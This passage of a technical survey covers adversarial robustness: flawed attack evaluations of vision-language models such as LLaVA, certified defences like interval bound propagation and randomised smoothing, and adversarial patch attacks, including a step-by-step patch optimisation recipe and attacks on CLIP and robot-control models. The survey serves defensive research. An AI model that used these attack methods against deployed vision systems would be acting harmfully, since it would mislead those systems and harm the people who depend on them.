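Weak tests can still make these models look robust. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran PGD on LLaVA-1.5-13B using 500 questions about photographs. Accuracy was 87.4% without an attack, 79.0% at 8/255 and still 51.4% at 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the picture entirely. Some questions are easy to guess without the picture, but an effective attack with that much freedom should lower accuracy far more. For Llama 3.2 Vision, accuracy rose from 33.0% at 8/255 to 37.4% at 128/255. By the checks above, this flat curve more likely reflects a weak attack, which used at most 30 steps, than the greater robustness that Fox and colleagues inferred. The model's clean accuracy was also only 42.8%, compared with the 75.2% Meta had reported, which suggests a problem with the set-up.

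Stronger attacks do much more damage. As described earlier, caption scores collapsed at 8/255 for a smaller LLaVA with an ordinary encoder. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also reports almost complete failure at that budget, while adversarially trained encoders preserved part of the performance. The encoder seems crucial. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, adversarial training of a LLaVA with an ordinary encoder worsened its results with and without an attack, but the same training helped when the encoder was already robust.

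APGD is still a standard attack for these models. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 100 steps of it at 2/255. It also uses a second test that attacks up to five reference answers per image and keeps the worst result. Scoring free text can require a judge, as Rando and colleagues warned. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a judge decides whether the model's description of the altered picture matches the attacker's target image.

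Old mistakes also recur. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports that random transformations of the picture raise an ordinary model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models. But the attacker knew the model's weights but not the transformations. Carlini and colleagues had rejected this kind of test in 2019, because a defence that resists an attacker who is unaware of it may still fail against one who knows about it. EOT is the obvious next attack to try. *PDA* (2026), by contrast, tests a defence based on random paraphrasing against EOT attacks that average over the paraphrases.

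### The case for proofs

A later attack can lower a robust accuracy measured only with attacks, as happened to thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all. A proof gives a lower bound that no attack can push the accuracy below. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests had a published robust accuracy of 96.38% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%. That leaves 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided, because AutoAttack failed on them but the proof doesn't cover them.

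Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs where they were available, but pointed out that a proof covers only the images someone has checked, not new ones. In 2019, proofs for arbitrary networks were often impractical even at modest sizes, and the best unproven defences had much higher estimated robustness than the proven ones. Attacks can test networks that proofs cannot yet handle, and a single misclassified image within the budget disproves a claim that the model is robust there.

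## Certified defences against norm-bounded changes

A certificate is a proof that no image in the perturbation set of a given original receives a different label. Because certified accuracy is based on such proofs, a better attack cannot lower it, though it can lower measured robust accuracy. For example, in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe a handwritten 8 for which PGD, with 200 steps and ten restarts, found no error at an L∞ budget of 0.1. An exhaustive search found a change within that budget that made the network classify the digit as a 2.

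A certificate shows that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a model that is confidently wrong about an image can have a valid certificate for the wrong label. They also distinguish robustness from certifiability. A network may resist every attack but be too complicated for anyone to prove that it does. A linear classifier is easy to certify because DeepFool's formula gives the exact distance from an image to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

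Deep networks have no such formula. For networks built from ReLU units, deciding exactly whether a label can change is NP-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Most certificates therefore use a bound that is faster to compute. If the bound is too loose, the method cannot prove that a network is robust, even when it is.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation follows the range of possible values through the network, one layer at a time. Each pixel value starts with a centre μ, its original value, and a radius r, which is the L∞ budget ε. A linear layer Wx + b turns these into

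new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry made positive. The radius formula follows from the same argument as FGSM's sign step. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so its output range runs from the ReLU of the lower end to the ReLU of the upper end.

An example image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and ε is 0.1. The first neuron adds the two pixel values, and the second neuron subtracts the second value from the first.

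| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Radius | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Range before the ReLU | 0.8 to 1.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Range after the ReLU | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.2 |

Suppose the two ReLUs output a₁ and a₂, and the correct class's logit exceeds its only rival's by s = a₁ − 2a₂ − 0.5. The lowest value of s that the ranges allow is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is negative, so there is no certificate. At ε = 0.05 the lowest value is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2, which is positive and proves that the label cannot change.

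The network is also robust at ε = 0.1. The true minimum of s is 0.1, which occurs when the pixels are at 0.6 and 0.4. Interval arithmetic gives −0.1 because it combines a₁ = 0.8, which requires both pixels to be at 0.4, with a₂ = 0.2, which requires them to be at 0.6 and 0.4, and no single image can meet both requirements. Interval arithmetic therefore certifies this network only up to a budget of 0.083, although its label is safe up to 0.125.

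Interval bounds lose information at every layer about which values can occur together, so the error grows with depth. Suppose a layer replaces two values with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Applying it twice returns the original values, so after ten such layers the true ranges are the same as at the start. But the computed interval radius grows by a factor of √2 in each layer, which makes the final ranges 32 times too wide.

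### Training a network to keep its bounds tight

These bounds are nearly useless on an ordinary network. Gowal and colleagues made them useful by including them in the training loss. For each image, they built a worst-case list of logits from the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others. They then trained on a weighted average of two cross-entropies, one on the true logits and one on the worst-case list. Training became unstable if they used the full ε and the full worst-case weight from the start, so they raised ε slowly from zero and increased the weight as training went on.

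Wide ranges now raise the loss, so training favours weights that keep them narrow. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals alone certified 31.56% of the test images, and an exact solver certified just 32.04% on the same network. The gap was wider at 2/255, where intervals certified 44.12% and the exact solver 50.02%. A training epoch on a small MNIST network took 3.5 seconds with this method, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for training with seven-step PGD.

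The trained networks lose a lot of ordinary accuracy. In figures compiled in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), a well-tuned network, interval-trained for perturbations of up to 8/255, classifies only 48.51% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training on tighter bounds usually gives worse results, apparently because they make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise.

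The better recent methods combine two losses instead. The loss on a PGD example is a lower bound on the worst-case loss and the interval loss is an upper bound, so a mixture can be closer to the worst-case loss than either. Melis and colleagues replace the PGD loss with one that trains the network to give an attacked image the probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher network gives the clean image. For perturbations up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, their network reached 65.08% certified accuracy and 79.21% clean accuracy, compared with 55.99% and 67.49% for training with the interval loss alone.

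### Tighter relaxations and branch and bound

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published a tighter bound in 2018, based on a convex relaxation of each ReLU. In the example, the second neuron's input h lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and over that range the ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its two end points:

a₂ ≤ 0.5h + 0.1

Since h is the first pixel value minus the second, substituting the line into s gives s ≥ 2x₂ − 0.7. The second pixel is at least 0.4, so s is at least 0.1, which gives the certificate that interval arithmetic could not. The line gives a tighter bound because it still depends on the pixels, whereas an interval keeps only a lower and an upper limit.

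The relaxation is exact here, but in a large network, every neuron whose input can have either sign adds some slack. Wong and Kolter avoided solving the relaxed problem in full by working with its dual, a companion problem in which any permitted solution gives a valid bound. Even so, a later version of the method took two minutes per epoch when Gowal and colleagues timed it on their small MNIST network.

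Branch and bound removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. If h is negative, a₂ is zero and s is at least 0.3. If h is positive, a₂ equals h and s is at least 0.1. Each case is linear, so the answer is exact. But the number of cases can double with every ambiguous neuron, so 20 of them can produce over a million cases. A verifier therefore computes a quick bound for each case first, and splits further only where that bound is too low to be conclusive.

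α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Melis and colleagues used, works this way. According to De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, the leading verifiers have converged on passing pairs of linear bounds through the network and using Lagrange multipliers to take account of the splits. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image.

Networks trained with PGD alone are still hard to certify. One such CIFAR-10 network had 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, but De Palma could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images, compared with 64.4% for a network trained with certification in mind. Network size also limits certification. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) proposes a tighter relaxation and tests it on networks of about a million parameters or fewer, roughly a thousandth the size of the largest adversarially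 trained models.

### Randomised smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier from any base classifier without analysing the network. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image, labels the result with the base classifier, repeats this many times, and returns the most common label.

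Let pA be the probability of the most common label under the noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change with an L2 norm below

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, and R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

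The formula comes from the worst case for the vote. When an attacker shifts the image, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Among all base classifiers that give the winning label 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. That boundary must lie 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the image. A shift of 0.3 towards it still leaves about 75% of the votes, and the share does not fall to half until the shift reaches 0.64. Since the base classifier could be this one, no larger radius can be proved from the vote shares alone.

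The proof does not depend on the base classifier's architecture, so the method works for networks of any size. In practice the base classifier must classify noisy images accurately, and Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. On full-size ImageNet they certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The larger radii required more noise, and accuracy on clean images fell from 67% for the classifier used for a radius of 0.5 to 44% for the one used for 3.0.

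The certificate holds only with high probability because nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, took a lower confidence limit on pA, and set pB to one minus that limit. If the network assigns 90,000 of the copies to the same class and σ is 0.5, the limit is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. With 90 out of only 100 copies, the limit drops to about 0.78 and the radius to 0.38. The limit can exceed the true pA, which makes the radius too large, but they chose it so that this happens with a probability of at most 0.1% for each image.

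Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, pA may be slightly below 1, so the largest provable radius is about 3.8σ.

### Networks with a limited slope

A different kind of L2 certificate is deterministic and needs only one pass through the network. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. When the logits have a known constant L in the L2 norm, no change shorter than

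(largest logit − second-largest logit) / (L√2)

can alter the label. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.5 between the two largest logits, the radius is 0.35.

A large gap guarantees little robustness unless L is small. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2, but the gap fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

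Any standard feed-forward network without attention layers has a Lipschitz constant, but multiplying the constants of its layers usually gives a bound too large to be useful. Designers therefore build every layer to have a constant of 1, often with orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the matrices orthogonal throughout training and replaces convolutions with simple shifts of features between neighbouring positions. The design scales to two billion parameters, whereas earlier networks of this kind mostly had 32 million or fewer.

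### The best certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

The table gives leading deterministic results from papers published in 2026. SortNet, an older network that also limits its slope by design, remains the best at 8/255 in the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

| Data | Allowed change | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
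| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | L∞ 1/255 | De Palma | 28.62% | 14.12% |
| ImageNet | L2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | L2 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Smoothing certifies more ImageNet images, though only with high probability. In 2019 it certified 37% at a radius of 1, still well above LipNeXt's 22.4%. The strongest versions first clean up the noisy copies with a diffusion model, so that an ordinary classifier can label them for the vote. Nicholas Carlini and co-authors used this method in 2022 to certify 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a further improvement from training the classifier to tolerate the denoiser's mistakes.

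*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5. It also reports 8.52% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25, although the ordinary voting formula with 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 0.95 at that σ. Its certificates must therefore rest on an additional argument, and comparisons with standard smoothing need care.

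Certified accuracy is far below the best accuracy measured under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leading adversarially trained model keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 35 points more than SortNet's certified accuracy. On ImageNet, the billion-parameter model of Wang and colleagues kept 70.4% accuracy under attacks with an L2 budget of 2, while Cohen and colleagues had certified 19% at the same budget. The certified ImageNet results for L∞ changes cover only downscaled images and a quarter of the usual budget.

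Most of this gap comes from restricting training to networks that a verifier can handle, and little of it comes from loose proofs. The 8/255 network of Melis and colleagues had 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 35.84%, so fewer than 1% of the images remain undecided. Its teacher network had 41.99% accuracy under attack and 73.55% on clean images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

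### Accuracy, cost and the size of the radius

The most obvious objection to certified defences is that they reduce clean accuracy. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues' network was right on only about half of clean images, almost 20 points below its teacher. The loss is now much smaller at small L2 radii. LipNeXt's 92.7% on CIFAR-10 is close to what the best adversarially trained models achieve, although it depends on synthetic training images from a diffusion model. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's 57.0% is still more than 30 points below the best ordinary classifiers, so this progress answers the objection only for small images.

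Certification time depends on the method. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a 2019 graphics card. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and with 100 it took 0.15 seconds. But the classifier then declined to answer on 12% of ordinary images, and an attacker can make it decline more often by pushing the vote towards a tie. Diffusion models add more computation. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based methods on ImageNet but certifies fewer images.

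A certificate is most useful when the system computes it for each image as it arrives, so speed matters. The defender then sees only the altered image x'. If the certified radius around x' is at least ε, the unknown original lies within that radius and must have the same label, so the attack has not changed the label. Networks with a limited slope can compute the certificate in a single pass.

A fast certificate can also be wrong. The proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found adversarial examples inside certified radii and showed that someone who controls the weights can produce false certificates for ordinary test images. Brau and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a faulty program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks succeeded on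 an even larger share. One common fault is to estimate L with a method that approaches the true value from below. Stopping early then makes L too small and the radius too large. Remedies include bounding the rounding error separately and estimating L from above.

The hardest objection to answer is that the certified radii are small. An L2 change of 1, spread evenly over 1,000 values, alters each by only about 8 steps on the 8-bit scale. Cohen and colleagues replied that larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, so smoothing can certify larger radii at higher resolution. Larger perturbation budgets are also less useful for CIFAR-10 than they appear, since some changes within 8/255 already alter what a person sees. Neither reply helps against an attacker who ignores the norm limit. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels can change a colour image by an L2 distance of up to about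 35, far beyond any radius in the table.

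## Adversarial patches: a different set of allowed changes

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels the attacker may set to any values, while the rest of the image is unchanged. A printed sticker in front of a camera has roughly this effect, since it can have any colours but covers only part of the view. The patch threat model restricts changes to this region, instead of limiting how far the attacker can change the image, as a norm budget does.

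### The patch perturbation set

A mask m gives the position of the patch. It is a list as long as the image, with 1 for every value inside the patch and 0 for every value outside. If p is a second image that holds the patch's content, the altered image is

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Take the four-pixel image (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90) and a patch two pixels wide. With m = (0, 1, 1, 0) and p = (0, 1, 0, 0), the result is (0.20, 1, 0, 0.90). Only the two middle entries of p matter.

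The perturbation set contains every image of this form where p has values between 0 and 1 and the mask is at an allowed position. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) uses one square of fixed size that can be anywhere in the image. The attacker may leave some pixels in the square unchanged, so the set also covers patches of every smaller shape that fits inside the square.

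*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues) gives the example of a 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 colour image. The patch covers 1,024 of 50,176 pixels, or about 2%. Its left edge can be in any of 224 − 32 + 1 = 193 columns and its top edge in any of 193 rows, so there are 37,249 possible locations. The patch has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are 256³⁰⁷² = 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible contents. A computer can check every location, but there are far too many possible contents to check them all.

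For any one patch location, the allowed images form a box in which 3,072 values vary freely and the others are fixed. The full set of allowed images is the union of 37,249 such boxes, and it isn't convex. For example, averaging two images with patches in opposite corners gives an image altered in both corners, which the threat model forbids. This is another reason why an attacker can't use a gradient to choose the location.

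### Expectation over transformation

An attacker who prints a patch cannot control exactly how a camera will see it. Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after a slight change of angle or lighting. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this problem with expectation over transformation (EOT), the method that attackers later used against randomised defences. Let r be a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of scale or added noise. For a target label t, EOT looks for the image x' that maximises

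the average over r of [ log P(t | r(x')) − λ · d(r(x'), r(x)) ]

P(t | r(x')) is the probability the model assigns to the target label after the transformation. The distance d measures how different the two transformed images look, and λ sets the weight of that difference. The attack draws new transformations at each gradient step and differentiates through them.

The logarithm penalises low probabilities heavily. Suppose one image gives the target a probability of 0.99 from one angle and 0.001 from another, while a second image gives 0.5 from both. The average log-probabilities are about −3.5 and −0.7, so the attack selects the second image, although the first is nearly certain to succeed from one angle.

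Athalye and colleagues made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target label. Under random rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise, Inception v3 gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. They also treated the rendering of a three-dimensional object as a transformation, and 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial surface pattern. The network classified it as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in 2. Tolerating a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change.

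### The universal patch of 2017

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the altered image resemble the original. They also averaged over scenes, so that one patch would work in pictures the attacker had never seen. Let A(p, x, l, r) be the image that results from transforming patch p by r and pasting it onto image x at location l. The attack maximises

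the average over x, l and r of log P(t | A(p, x, l, r))

Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a photograph, a location, a rotation and a scale at random.
2. Transform the patch and paste it onto the photograph.
3. Compute the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to the patch.
4. Change the patch in the direction that raises this probability, then draw again.

Brown and colleagues compared three versions of the attack with "toaster" as the target. In the first, they trained and tested the patch on a single ImageNet network. In the second, they trained one patch on five networks together and averaged its success over the same five. In the third, they trained the patch on four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster. They tested each patch size on 400 photographs, with the patch at random locations.

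The optimised patches worked far better than the real toaster, so they did more than add a picture of the target class. They also had to be fairly large. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) noted in *LaVAN* that a white-box patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of tests. On a 224 by 224 image, that is a square about 71 pixels wide.

For a physical test, the team printed the patch and put it on a table beside a banana. The VGG16 network classified the scene as a banana with 97% confidence before the patch was added, and as a toaster with 99% confidence afterwards. VGG16 was one of the five networks used to make this patch, so the demonstration was a white-box attack. The patch also had some effect on a phone application that the team had not trained it against, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

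The team also disguised the patch. One way to do this is to keep every value of p within ε of a chosen starting picture, which applies an L∞ budget to the sticker instead of the scene. In the experiment, they penalised the L2 distance from a tie-dye pattern and cut the patch into a peace sign. The disguised patch kept much of its effect but had to cover about 35% of the image for a similar success rate.

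### LaVAN and smaller patches

Karmon and colleagues asked how small a patch could be if it only had to work on digital images. Their attack, LaVAN, used 42 by 42 pixel squares on 299 by 299 images, again 2% of the area, and usually put them near a corner to avoid the main object. It raises the target's logit and lowers that of the class the network currently predicts, much as the Carlini-Wagner margin does.

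In some tests they let the patch take values outside the range from 0 to 1, which no image file or printer can reproduce. The table gives the results on Inception v3. They trained the universal patches at random locations on 100 images and tested them in the bottom right corner of 100 new images.

| Patch | Allowed values | Target label ranked first | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for one image and location | any number | 91% | 98% |
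| Universal | any number | 89% | 100% |
| Universal | 0 to 1 | 74.1% | 78.9% |

Only the last row fits the patch threat model that defences use. The results also depended heavily on the target class. With valid pixel values, the "baseball" patch gave its target an average probability of 0.98 on pictures of bananas, while the "volcano" patch gave its target 0.06. Karmon and colleagues suggested that a small patch can imitate a local texture more easily than the overall shape of a scene.

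When a patch made for a single image was moved by one pixel, the original label returned. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) describes LaVAN as weak against changes in both rotation and location. The point about location is too broad, because a universal LaVAN patch with unrestricted values gave its target class at least 90% confidence at 83% of the positions tested. LaVAN did not train its patches for rotation or scale, or on several networks at once, which probably explains much of the difference in size from the 2017 patch.

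The two teams disagree about why patches work. Brown and colleagues argued that a classifier must choose one label for a scene with several objects, so it learns to find the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by changing the whole attacked image, step by step, until the network gave the original label again. They looked for the 42 by 42 square where these corrections were largest. It overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases, and in under 1% for most versions of the test. A square placed at random would overlap a corner patch about 2.7% of the time. This counts against a simple salience explanation, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the patch, because the places where small changes most easily restore the label may not be where the error came from.

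### Patches measured in the usual norms

A patch can turn a value from 0 to 1, so the L∞ norm of the change can reach 1. If all 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 patch change by 1, the L2 norm is √3,072, or about 55. On most images the maximum is lower, because a value of 0.7, for example, can change by at most 0.7, by falling to 0. But every value can move by at least 0.5 in one direction, so an attacker can always reach an L2 norm of about 28.

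| Allowed change to a 224 × 224 colour image | Values that may change | Largest L∞ norm | Largest L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ budget of 4/255 | 150,528 | 0.016 | 6.1 |
| L2 budget of 3 | 150,528 | 1 | 3 |
| 32 × 32 patch | 3,072 | 1 | 55 |

The first row is the usual L∞ budget for ImageNet, and 3 was the largest ImageNet radius quoted earlier for randomised smoothing. A certificate for the first budget covers a patched image only if every value in the patch is within 4 brightness levels of the original. At most 9 of the 256 levels qualify for each value, so the certificate covers about one in 10⁴⁴⁶⁷ of the possible patch contents. These patches hardly change the picture, so an attacker has no reason to choose them.

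Enlarging the certified ball to cover patches doesn't help. An L∞ ball would need a radius of 1, which contains every possible image, so only a classifier that gives all images the same label could have such a certificate. An L2 ball would need a radius of about 55. Smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, so the noise would need a standard deviation of more than 14. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would leave hardly any trace of the picture. A useful patch certificate has to use the fact that 98% of the image is unchanged, which a norm ball cannot represent.

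### A patch against a linear model

The linear score w·x shows how a small patch can have as much influence as a change to the whole image. Let m̄ be the average size of a weight. Under an L∞ budget ε, an attacker can shift the score of a 224 by 224 colour image by 150,528 · m̄ · ε. A patch that moves 3,072 values by 1 each, all in the helpful direction, shifts it by 3,072 · m̄. The two are equal when

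ε = 3,072 / 150,528 = 1/49 ≈ 0.020

or about 5/255, slightly more than the usual ImageNet budget. In this calculation, the equivalent ε is simply the share of the image that the patch covers. A 50 by 50 patch covers 5% and corresponds to about 13/255.

The comparison depends on three assumptions:

- **Every value can move by 1.** This requires an original value at the opposite end of the range. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the brightness of the pixels, the average possible movement is 0.5, and the equivalent budget falls to about 2.6/255.
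- **The weights under the patch are of average size.** The attacker can choose a better location. Exactly 49 such patches tile the image, so at least one tile has an average weight no smaller than that of the whole image. If the weights there are three times as large, the equivalent budget is about 16/255.
- **The score is linear.** A deep network is nearly linear only close to the original image, and a patch changes some values by the full range. The calculation therefore gives a sense of scale and cannot predict whether a patch will fool a particular network.

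Resistance to L∞ attacks is also a poor guide to resistance to patches, because the effect of an L∞ attack on a linear score depends on ‖w‖₁ and not on where the weights are. Suppose one classifier spreads its weights evenly over the image and another, with the same ‖w‖₁, has them all in one 32 by 32 square. A patch of that size can cover 1/49 of the first classifier's total weight and all of the second's.

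### Testing norm-trained models with patches

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether robustness to small changes carries over to physically realizable attacks. They trained networks to recognise ten people, then attacked the networks by digitally adding patterned spectacle frames that covered 6.5% of the pixels. The frames have a fixed shape and position, so the attacker has less freedom than in the patch threat model.

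A network trained with PGD on budgets rising to 16/255 kept 73.6% accuracy against an L∞ attack at 8/255, but no adversarially trained network stayed above 40% against the frames once the attack was strong enough. The contrast was greater for randomised smoothing, which kept 83.0% accuracy with σ = 1 under an L2 attack with a budget of 3. No smoothed network exceeded 20% against the frames, even when the attack was fairly weak. The networks resisted the kinds of changes they were trained for, so their failure against the frames comes from the mismatch between the threat models.

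Norm-based training can help against patches. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made ten 50 by 50 patches on three older networks and tested them on 127 models. Three adversarially trained models lost between 13 and 16 points of accuracy and almost never gave the attacker's chosen label, while three ordinary models lost 20 to 28 points. But these were transfer attacks, and patches made directly on the target model can do much more damage.

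*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives clearer evidence that a network can be more robust than another to PGD but less robust to patches. It compared DeiT-S, a vision transformer, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.001, the transformer's accuracy was 18.7 points higher. When the attacker could instead rewrite one 16 by 16 pixel square, or 1/196 of the image, the transformer's accuracy was 16.3 points lower. The attack chose the square that most influenced the rest of the image through the transformer's attention layers, then optimised its content to draw still more attention.

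More recent models are also vulnerable. *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) tested patches on four transformers trained to detect whether a picture contains a person. The patches hid the person in 40% to nearly 100% of cases, but they covered 30% to 60% of the image, so some successes may come from blocking the view. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a universal patch for infrared images that makes CLIP, an image encoder used in many vision-language models, classify people as zebras, giraffes or frisbees. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) extends patch attacks to vision-language models that return no scores.

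### What patch attacks take from the earlier methods

PGD needs only small changes to optimise a patch. The attacker computes the gradient as before but updates only the values inside the mask, and clips them to the range from 0 to 1 with no budget ε. Since the gradient can't move the patch, Wu and colleagues chose the location separately. They slid a plain grey rectangle over the image, kept the position where it raised the loss most, and ran PGD there. A faster version used the size of the gradient to pick 10 or 30 candidate positions and tested only those. Both versions can miss the best location, because the position where a grey rectangle raises the loss most may not be the best one for an optimised pattern.

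Adversarial training can use this attack too. Wu and colleagues trained networks on these rectangles and tested them on stop signs with digitally added stickers. Accuracy stayed above 90%, while the best network trained on L∞ attacks fell below 50%. The 90% is again only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reverses the roles in adversarial training to make a patch transfer between models that control robots. An inner step makes tiny changes to each image that weaken the patch, and an outer step improves the patch on the changed images. The resulting patch depends less on the peculiarities of the model used to make it.

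The L0 attacks contributed the idea of changing a few pixels by any amount. A patch is a special case in which the changed pixels must be next to each other. This makes the attacker weaker than one who can alter any 1,024 pixels, but adjacent changes are much easier to make with a sticker. LaVAN and the query-based patch search by Croce and colleagues both still use the margin loss.

Unlike the earlier perturbations, which were meant to be imperceptible, a patch is plain to see. Brown and colleagues argued that many systems run without anyone checking each image, and that a person who did notice a patch might take it for art. Wu and colleagues similarly argued that a few stickers on a stop sign look like vandalism, but a poster over the whole sign would arouse suspicion. In this threat model, a limit on the patch's size replaces ε as the constraint on the attacker.

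FGSM, DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attacks, ZOO and PGD all start from a particular image, whereas a universal patch is designed to work on many images. One person can design the patch and others can print it without any knowledge of the model. Defences still have to consider patches made for a single image, because these can be smaller and more effective. A proof that no patch can change the label of an image covers both kinds.

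### What a patch defence must withstand

A defence needs an assumed maximum patch size, just as a norm-based defence needs a value of ε. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, assume that the defender can make a cautious estimate of it. Within that size, an image counts as robust only if the label stays correct in the worst case. The defence must therefore withstand:

- **Any content.** It cannot rely on patches having bright colours, sharp edges or any other typical look, since the attacker can choose among all 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ patterns.
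- **Any location.** The patch may cover the object itself. If it hides a small object completely, even a perfect classifier may be unable to recover the label, so some images can never count as robust.
- **An attacker who knows the defence.** The attacker may have the model's parameters and every detail of how the defence processes an image.

Two early defences failed because they relied on how patches usually look or behave. Local gradient smoothing dims areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to do in a patch. Digital watermarking masks areas where the loss has unusually large gradients. Chiang and colleagues attacked both, first ignoring the defence and then including it in the gradient computation. They used BPDA for digital watermarking because it has a non-differentiable step. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

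| Defence | Patch size | Attack that ignores the defence | Attack that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | 42 × 42 | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking | 60 × 60 | 45% | 5% |

The attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image, so free choice of location would probably have lowered these figures further. The paper that introduced local gradient smoothing had reported that it resisted BPDA. Attacks that account for the defence still routinely break patch defences that have no proofs, according to *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026).

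## Certified patch defences that limit a patch's influence

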